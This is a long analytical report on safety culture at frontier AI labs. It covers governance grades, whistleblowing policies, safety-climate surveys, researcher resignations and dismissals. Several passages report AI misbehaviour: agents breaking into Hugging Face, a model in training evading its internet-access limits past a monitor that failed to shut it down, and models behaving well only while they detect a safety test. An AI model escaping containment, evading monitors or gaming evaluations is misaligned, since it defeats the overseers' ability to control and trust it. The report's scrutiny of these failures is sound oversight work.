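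The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, also grades most of the companies on governance. Anthropic again had the best overall grade, a C+. The governance grade covers four indicators: the company's legal structure, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and what has happened when people spoke up. The experts did not grade whistleblowing separately.

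| Company | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Index governance grade, December 2025 | Index governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C- |
| Meta | 15% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both projects ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second among these five, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because both relied heavily on what the companies had published. Small changes between the two editions may not mean much, since a new expert had joined the panel and the weights were not fixed. Part of xAI's fall to an F could reflect missing information, because it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition.

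The findings on whistleblowing are more useful than the grades. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The policies were strongest on how to make a report and weakest on what should happen afterwards. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero in areas such as standards for investigations.

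The reviewers also found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. Meta's policy was reasonable, but the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers noted complaints of retaliation and employees' objections to military contracts. They also cited the alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, and retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault at Alibaba. These findings are closer to evidence of culture than any framework score because they concern what happened to people, but they cover only cases that became public.

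Z.ai, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral were harder to grade. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation. A company may have no known whistleblowers because it treats its staff well or because it has frightened them into silence. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

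The companies have said little about the method. After the December edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). OpenAI said it shared its frameworks and research to help raise industry standards, a reply The American Bazaar also carried. None of the three companies disputed a particular grade in these replies.

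Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the July edition of the index penalises companies that release their models' files, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit for tests of how models behave, but not for whistleblowing, since Mistral could release its models and still publish a whistleblowing policy for its own staff.

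Axios cautioned that several of the panel's members are prominent researchers or advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel might grade every company harshly, but that wouldn't affect the ranking much. A bigger problem is that two of the indicators, both outside the governance area, reward agreement with the institute's own outlook. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The other is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A lab could score better on both by publicly agreeing with the institute, without becoming any more careful.

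### What technology workers told interviewers

Interviews can reveal what documents leave out. However, the best-known interview studies predate most of the labs' safety frameworks, and their participants worked mainly on ethics or ordinary software, so the studies are most useful as historical evidence.

In a study published in 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring AI ethics into technology products. Their companies had announced principles, but these had little to do with daily work. Managers organised work around product launches, and raising an ethical concern usually meant giving a reason for delay. Managers also rewarded measurable results, and nobody had a good way to measure the harm avoided.

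These workers had little formal power, so they built relationships with product teams and tried to persuade them one at a time. This could work well, but when the company reorganised and the people they had persuaded moved elsewhere, they had to start again. Raising a problem was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

David Widder and colleagues, also in 2023, asked a wider range of software engineers about their ethical concerns at work. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses and doubts about whether their industry should exist. Many engineers easily recognised a problem but could not act on it, because they feared for their jobs or because the company gained from leaving things as they were. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers needed collective power more than they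 needed help spotting ethical issues.

Neither study can show how common these experiences were, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a researcher. The studies are more convincing on how influence works. Safety staff at a large lab now have more formal standing than Ali's interviewees did, since the lab's rules may require their report before a release. But reorganisation is still a threat, as OpenAI showed when it broke up its Superalignment team.

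No comparable interview study or staff survey from inside the leading labs seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to companies, so the answers presumably reflect official positions. Staff signatures, such as those on *Pacing the Frontier*, come from people who chose to sign, so they can't replace a survey of all staff.

### Borrowing from accident research

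Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI labs face the same pressures that came before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

They describe four mechanisms:

1. **Production pressure.** People who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
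2. **False assurance.** People take each success as evidence that the next attempt will be safe.
3. **Structural secrecy.** The division of work between departments keeps a warning from those who could act on it.
4. **Weakened oversight.** Regulators come to trust the organisation they are supposed to check.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition because their instruments gave confusing readings. They had long dealt with small faults informally without reporting them, so nobody had analysed what the faults might mean together. At Boeing, engineers gave a piece of flight software more and more control over the aircraft while letting it depend on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator, whose managers overruled objections from their own engineers.

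These accounts are strong evidence about the accidents, which official inquiries examined in great detail. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts can't show how often the same pressures lead to disaster, because they chose well-documented failures and left out organisations that felt the pressure and had no accident. They cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found these dynamics in every industry. This suggests that the dynamics are common, but not that they reliably predict disaster.

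Barkett and colleagues apply the theory of normalisation of deviance to AI mostly by analogy. They draw on published material, including the public statements of researchers who resigned and OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is direct evidence that OpenAI's containment failed. But to show normalisation of deviance, they would need evidence of a series of earlier decisions in which staff accepted weaker and weaker containment. The theory is also hard to refute from outside the labs, because a release that goes well counts as false assurance and one that goes badly counts as confirmation.

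xAI offers a more specific example of a standard that moved, which Stelling and colleagues mention in a footnote. The company's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework appeared in August without them. xAI may have had technical reasons, and a draft binds nobody. It may also have removed the thresholds quite deliberately, which wouldn't be normalisation of deviance in Diane Vaughan's sense. Only someone who was in the room, or who has read the minutes, could say which it was.

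Kroll and colleagues cover more disasters and draw different lessons from them. One is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Its makers were so confident in the design that operators and regulators repeatedly discounted reports of harm. Their best evidence about AI is a hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they did not see the danger in using the cost of past care to measure illness. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions.

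A real system caused that harm, but the example comes from healthcare and doesn't reveal much about how an AI lab is run. For the broader claim that the preconditions of disaster exist throughout the technology industry, Kroll and colleagues write that "workers and experts will recognize these factors". Many probably will, but that doesn't show how common the factors are. Their paper is more useful as a list of things to look for, such as whether a company rewards its "curmudgeons", the people who habitually find fault with plans.

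### How safety-climate surveys work

Other industries check such things by asking their staff. A safety-climate survey measures how much priority people think their organisation gives to safety at a particular time. These perceptions are easier to measure than what Edgar Schein called assumptions. Dov Zohar published an early version in 1980, a 40-item questionnaire for workers in 20 Israeli factories.

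In most surveys, people rate how far they agree with a list of statements. A widely used American hospital survey covers whether staff feel free to question the decisions of people with more authority, and whether they think others hold their mistakes against them. Hospitals can send their results to a national database and compare themselves with others. Another popular hospital questionnaire derives from one for airline crews. Analysts usually average the answers for a team or site and check that colleagues gave similar answers, because a climate is something a group shares.

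Safety climate surveys predict accidents only modestly. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found a correlation of about -0.22 between safety climate and accidents. Workplaces with better scores tended to have fewer accidents, but the scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accidents. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation, nearly -0.4, when researchers had measured the climate of whole work groups and not just individuals' impressions.

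The direction of cause is also uncertain. Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported in 2010 that injuries predicted safety climate scores better than the scores predicted injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt naturally think less of their employer's safety. For AI, the greater worry is that staff at a lab that has avoided accidents by luck may rate its safety highly. A survey of almost every American nuclear plant found that culture scores correlated with current safety performance, but their link to later performance was less clear.

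Most of this research concerns injuries to individual workers, which are frequent enough to count but are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was managing its most dangerous processes well. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it treated fewer offensive chatbot answers as evidence that it could contain a dangerous model.

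### What a lab would have to measure

None of the leading labs appears to have published a safety-climate survey of its staff. Some may have run one privately, since the EU's code of practice lists anonymous surveys among the signs of a healthy risk culture. A private survey could help managers, but outsiders couldn't use it to compare labs.

Almost everyone at a lab will agree that safety matters, so a useful survey would ask about decisions people have seen. It could ask a researcher whether anyone softened her last risk report before it reached the people deciding on a launch, and whether anyone in her department has been promoted after holding up a launch. It could also ask whether she knows who can stop a training run, and whether her manager would support her if she asked for one to be stopped.

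Surveys should include engineers, product managers and sales staff as well as safety staff. If only the safety team feels free to object, caution is limited to one department and the lab lacks a safety culture. The results should be available by team, since a company-wide average can hide one group that is afraid of its manager. In a team of five, though, that manager might guess who wrote what, so small teams would have to be combined. If the results will be public, employees who own shares have a financial reason to rate the company favorably. Publishing the response rate would help, because the most frightened or cynical people may not answer.

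The lab would then need to compare the answers with smaller events, such as skipped safeguards, near misses and ignored alarms, because disasters are too rare. OpenAI, for example, could use its monitoring system to count how often staff paused an activity after an alarm. A rise in reported near misses may mean either that work has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest about reporting them.

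Researchers can also check whether people follow a norm without asking them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine papers discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The study was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding, and the papers don't represent any particular lab. Even so, it suggests researchers find it easier to admit a limitation than to arrange for someone else to test the result.

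Answering the most sensitive questions requires access that no questionnaire provides. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine a lab's internal records and interview its staff, with periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture. An auditor could compare a final risk report with its earlier drafts and ask the author why they differ. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and depend less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

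## Resignations and what they show

Because there are no published staff surveys, much of what outsiders know about daily life in the labs comes from people who have just left. Like a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail, a departing employee's account can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for but can't show how common it is. How far to trust an account depends on what the writer could observe. The head of a research team is a better witness to how much computing power the team received than to what the board was thinking.

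### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020, when he left to start what became Anthropic. Several colleagues also left, including his sister Daniela, who had led safety and policy. Few people knew more than this group about how OpenAI made decisions, but they published no complaint at the time. OpenAI announced the departure in friendly terms, saying that Amodei shared its goal of responsible AI and that the new project would probably involve less product development and more research.

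In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because he opposed selling AI. He said he had his own view of how to build it carefully, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. He made this vague complaint about OpenAI's leaders four years after leaving, while running a competitor, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI handled safety in 2020.

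The consequences are clearer. The departure led to a new lab with its own safety framework and an unusual board, and it also added a strong competitor to a race that many of those who resigned later complained about.

### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and co-led its Superalignment team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his resignation on 17 May 2024. In a thread on X, Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

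In the rest of the thread, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and had finally reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and research on their effects on society. Lawfare also quotes his statement that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by urging the remaining staff to take their work as seriously as it deserved, and said he believed they could change the culture.

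Leike's evidence about computing power is strong because his own team needed it and Fortune later reported that the company had not kept its 20% promise. His statement about culture is harder to check. As an executive, he could see how the company set priorities, but he did not name a launch that had gone ahead against safety advice.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company had already broken up the Superalignment team. Eleven days after Leike's thread, it announced a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. Leike's criticism may have hastened this, but so may the scandal over exit agreements, which broke in the same fortnight. The committee also did not directly address his complaint, since it gave researchers no more computing power. Leike joined Anthropic that month.

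Lawfare concludes that the best explanation for what happened to the team is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, which is a stronger claim than Leike made. In a weak safety culture, managers often sincerely believe in a danger but still give the computing power to the product that ships next month.

Other departures followed. Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one, without coordinating.

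The people on such lists did not all have the same complaint. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman in 2023, said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Schulman also went to Anthropic, to focus on alignment, but he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in the field. Either man may have said this out of politeness, but anyone who counts their departures as evidence against OpenAI has to disregard what they said.

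### Miles Brundage and the people who followed him

Miles Brundage had advised OpenAI on policy for years. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he was leading the AGI Readiness team, which considered which policies would help the company and society at large. He was therefore well placed to judge whether OpenAI was ready for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this.

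He left mainly for independence. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what its staff wrote, that he found it hard to publish on subjects he considered important. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes his view that he could be "more effective externally". His account is modest but useful evidence about candour. He complained that public relations made it slower and harder to speak, but he did not accuse anyone of suppressing a test result.

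OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to leave, and it disbanded his team. He later led the work on outside auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. That work would have been hard to do as credibly from inside a company that auditors would have to examine.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon after he did. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* quotes her message to colleagues, in which she wrote that she was leaving after almost three and a half years. Her reasons included Brundage's exit and the end of the team. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left late in 2024 and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible has to speed up if a competitor cuts corners.

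### Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma

In February 2026 two researchers left different labs within days of each other, and journalists often mentioned them together, although they had little in common.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned as the company began to test advertising in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. But people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and she feared that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its rules, but worried about later ones because the company was creating a strong financial reason to override those rules. OpenAI had already promised that advertisers would neither influence ChatGPT's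 answers nor see people's conversations, and it continued the test.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which studied defences against misuse. His farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril", and the peril he had in mind went well beyond AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he said this of himself and society as well as Anthropic. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been in charge of all its safety work.

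Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. His letter is too general to show whether this was connected to his resignation. He had probably heard about the change beforehand, but he didn't mention it.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he had done this for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier in 2026, at Anthropic, whose reputation for safety had helped attract him. Few people have worked at both companies so recently. The job would have shown him how fast the models were improving and what colleagues said in private, but it probably gave him no special view of release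 decisions.

In seven posts on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives toned this down for the press. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced his posts in Turkish, including his comparison of the two labs. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were trying to build self-improving AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a private company should not start such a gamble.

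He was more hopeful about coordination, and thought that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American labs easier to reach. He was less confident about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the posts' audience at 100 million people after two days. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put it at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the audience for Leike's resignation. These figures measure how alarmed people were, but they don't make Coxon's observations more reliable than Leike's.

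The replies from his former colleagues are better evidence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and the company had no plan yet. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger was referring to a plan for aligning superintelligence, and said Anthropic was doing its best but was not on track to have one. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. A month later, Financial Express attributed the warning to Anthropic, though it was one employee's estimate.

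Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Within days he published a proposal for slowing down the whole industry. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but the idea was not new to Amodei, who had signed a statement in July about giving the industry the option to buy time.

Anthropic did well by the standard of James Reason's reporting culture. A senior researcher said publicly that the company lacked a solution to its central problem, and its chief executive largely agreed, though such admissions are bad advertising. But the nuclear industry's test is what staff do after hearing bad news, and most of Anthropic's staff went back to work on the next model.

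paddo argues that if the chief executive agrees with the man who resigned, they were never disagreeing about facts. That is mostly right, though one factual question does divide them. Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if other companies would build the same systems less carefully without it, and if an agreement to slow down is unlikely or would take too long. Coxon thought better courses were available. Neither side can observe what would happen if Anthropic stopped.

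### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he had also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*. He therefore knew the rules for releasing a model and had repeatedly watched people apply them. Of the people who have resigned publicly, he was probably the best placed to judge the everyday habits that make up a safety culture.

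His essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI owes its success to trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they appear.
2. A company that works this way is bound to have failures from time to time, and the damage from each grows with the abilities of the models.
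3. The failures have begun. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. After OpenAI had improved its security, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and a monitoring system that should have shut it down only alerted staff.
4. Some failures may be irreversible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had warned that a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control.
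5. Nobody can learn from a mistake that leaves no second chance, so "the time for trial and error is over".
6. The people involved are clever, hard-working and well-meaning, and the incidents are typical of an industry that works at such speed. The cause therefore lies deeper than particular rules or laws, in the culture.

Robinson concluded that labs should use the expertise of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which plan slowly and add layers of backup so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). He also concluded that researchers need new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should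 be regulated like nuclear power plants* gives one reason: a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts.

OpenAI answered that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company was working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI did not announce any new measure in response to the essay.

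OpenAI had a fair point about holding models back. That same week, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The pauses in training better support Robinson's view, since OpenAI ordered them after its agents had already escaped.

His third step has a gap, because iterative deployment is a policy about releasing models to the public, and both of his OpenAI examples happened during testing and training. They are evidence of the wider habit he describes, which is to rely on being able to fix things later. But a company that gave up iterative deployment could still let an agent escape from a badly sealed test environment.

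Robinson also makes the contrast between culture and rules too sharp. A shutdown system that fails to shut anything down suggests that writing another rule is not enough, but the nuclear industry's careful culture depends on rules. Plant staff have to test the emergency equipment on a schedule, and an inspector checks that they did. That culture also owes a good deal to trial and error, since the phrase "safety culture" came out of the Chernobyl accident. Robinson's best answer is in his fourth step, because the nuclear industry survived its accidents and could learn from them.

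His second remedy, new science, has little to do with culture. If models can behave differently when they detect no monitoring, even the most conscientious staff could approve a dangerous one. A better culture would help mainly by making staff willing to wait for better tests.

### Four kinds of complaint

People often cite these resignations together as proof that the labs neglect safety, but only some of them bear on that directly.

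| Complaint | Who made it | What it can show about a lab's safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| Too few resources | Leike | A good deal, because records of computing power and staff could confirm it |
| Commercial pressure | Leike, Hitzig, Robinson | A good deal if a safety decision gave way to a launch or to revenue |
| Distrust of leaders | Kokotajlo, and to some extent Leike and Amodei | Something, if the leaders misled staff about safety |
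| Objection to the whole enterprise | Coxon, Adler | Little about everyday decisions, because even a very careful lab would face it |

Hitzig belongs in the second row, with some reservation, because the harm she feared was manipulation, which some people would consider a consumer protection issue. But her reasoning is about safety culture, since she predicted that the company would stop following a rule once it became expensive.

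Sharma was too vague to classify. Robinson partly fits the row on commercial pressure, since he complained about the sprint from launch to launch. His main charge, that good people had careless habits, is the most direct criticism of a safety culture in any of these cases.

Some departures arose from other disputes. Gizmodo reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon but said she deeply respected Altman and the team. She objected to what a customer might do with AI and to how quickly OpenAI had made the agreement. When Brundage left, a former colleague was accusing OpenAI of breaking copyright law in training its models, which is a separate issue from how carefully it tests them.

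### Whether to leave or stay

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for a dissatisfied member of an organisation, who can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). Hirschman, an economist, noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses them just when it needs their complaints. But the possibility of leaving also gives complaints more weight, because managers listen more carefully to someone they might lose.

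Robinson wrote in his essay that he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Whoever took over his safety reports might well be less willing to annoy people. On the other hand, an employee could hardly have published that essay, and a safety report with a respected name behind it may reassure the public more than it should.

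The effect of a resignation also depends on the job. A lab loses some of the scarce skill it needs to build the next model when a pretraining researcher leaves, but if a safety researcher leaves, the launch may go ahead with one fewer person to object. Coxon admitted that his exit would not slow the race. He asked researchers at the labs to consider using the moment to demand different conditions, which they could do only if they had not already resigned.

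A well-known risk of staying for influence is that a person can always find a reason to save it for a more important decision, and after a few years may have accepted everything she stayed to prevent. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave and showing it to a friend outside the company. Leaving for a more careful lab avoids the risk for a while. Amodei's group did this in 2020 and Leike in 2024, but Coxon, who had also moved to Anthropic, decided within a year that it had not solved the problem.

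In all of these cases, the person who left lost more than the company did. Coxon had been at Anthropic so briefly that he probably gave up most of the equity it had promised him. The companies faced some embarrassment and had to recruit replacements.

### Who gets counted

Resignations are a badly biased sample because people choose to leave, and only those with something to say publish their reasons. Someone who was happy with a lab's precautions and left to look after a baby is unlikely to write an article about it. One exception is Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool. He wrote in 2025 that he had left because he wanted a fresh start, and that OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders might guess, most of it on practical matters such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons.

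Contracts also distort the sample, and the distortion has changed over time. OpenAI's ban on criticism dated from 2019 and ended in 2024. Part of any increase in public complaints between 2021 and 2026 is therefore due to people being allowed to criticize the company, so the increase alone doesn't show that the culture collapsed. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and they may explain why people who leave describe the atmosphere in detail but seldom describe a particular test that somebody ignored, which would be much better evidence.

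Departures are also not independent of one another. Campbell left partly because Brundage had, and OpenAI broke up teams after their leaders left. Five resignations from one group of friends may reflect a single decision by management, so counting them as five warnings would overstate the evidence.

Turnover is high throughout the industry because rivals offer very high pay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about ten people in two years. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures among OpenAI's AGI safety staff within months, which looks unusual. But he decided who belonged to that group, and it was small enough for a few friendships to affect the total.

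A fair comparison would list a lab's safety staff at the start of a year, before anyone knew who would leave, and follow them alongside other researchers at the same lab with similar seniority, length of service and vesting dates. It would count resignations, dismissals and transfers separately, since a lab can empty a safety team without anyone leaving the company. Recording where people went would also help, because a safety researcher who moves to the same job at a rival is probably dissatisfied with her employer, or better paid, while one who leaves AI altogether may object to developing it at all.

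Even a large difference in departure rates would not show why safety researchers leave. They may leave because managers ignore them, or because governments and non-profits have begun to hire people with their skills. To find out, someone independent would have to interview those who left, including those who left quietly, and ask colleagues who stayed the same questions. The labs already have the personnel records needed to calculate departure rates and could publish the rates without naming anyone, but none of the leading labs appears to have done so.

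## Dismissals and the line between dissent and misconduct

When a researcher resigns, she chooses the timing and the reason she gives, but when a lab dismisses her, outsiders have to choose between her account and the lab's. The best-known disputes over dismissals took place at Google in 2020 and 2021 and at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026. In most of them, the employer said the employee had mishandled information, while the employee thought the real reason was their criticism.

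### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would work out a leaving date if it refused. She also complained to an internal mailing list that the company's diversity work achieved nothing. On 2 December Google accepted what it called her resignation, effective immediately, and described her message to the list as inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

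Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, instead of the required two weeks. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers on shorter notice. If they were right, managers had seldom enforced the two-week rule before this paper.

Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It accused her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about that treatment and about race and gender inequality. Both accounts could be true, since an employee may break a data rule while collecting evidence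 for a complaint. Dean later conceded that Google should have handled Gebru's departure more sensitively, and he promised new procedures for such exits.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* repeated a report that the two had allegedly leaked information, but it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Sam Altman the previous November. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return. Some outsiders therefore suspected a motive unrelated to secrecy or safety.

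According to a 2026 Free Press Journal article, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that when he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had also written a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign spies, and had given it to board members. By his account, OpenAI told him that this memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

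Izmailov does not seem to have published an account of his own, so outsiders know almost nothing about his case.

Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, yet he lost his job over a rule about sharing information. Such rules can affect people with quite different opinions, because anyone who asks an outsider for advice on safety has to decide what to show them.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

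Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all did safety work at OpenAI that brought them into contact with people elsewhere. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He also studied monitorability, which is how well humans can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Balesni worked on monitorability too and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its work on safety cases.

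The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid model designs that hide more of the reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had hired him to help read the logs of the attack. They communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

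On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. Security officers called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The officers found that chats with Greenblatt on some of the phones had been set to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal.

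Each of them reports being given a different reason. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and a guard then walked him out. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

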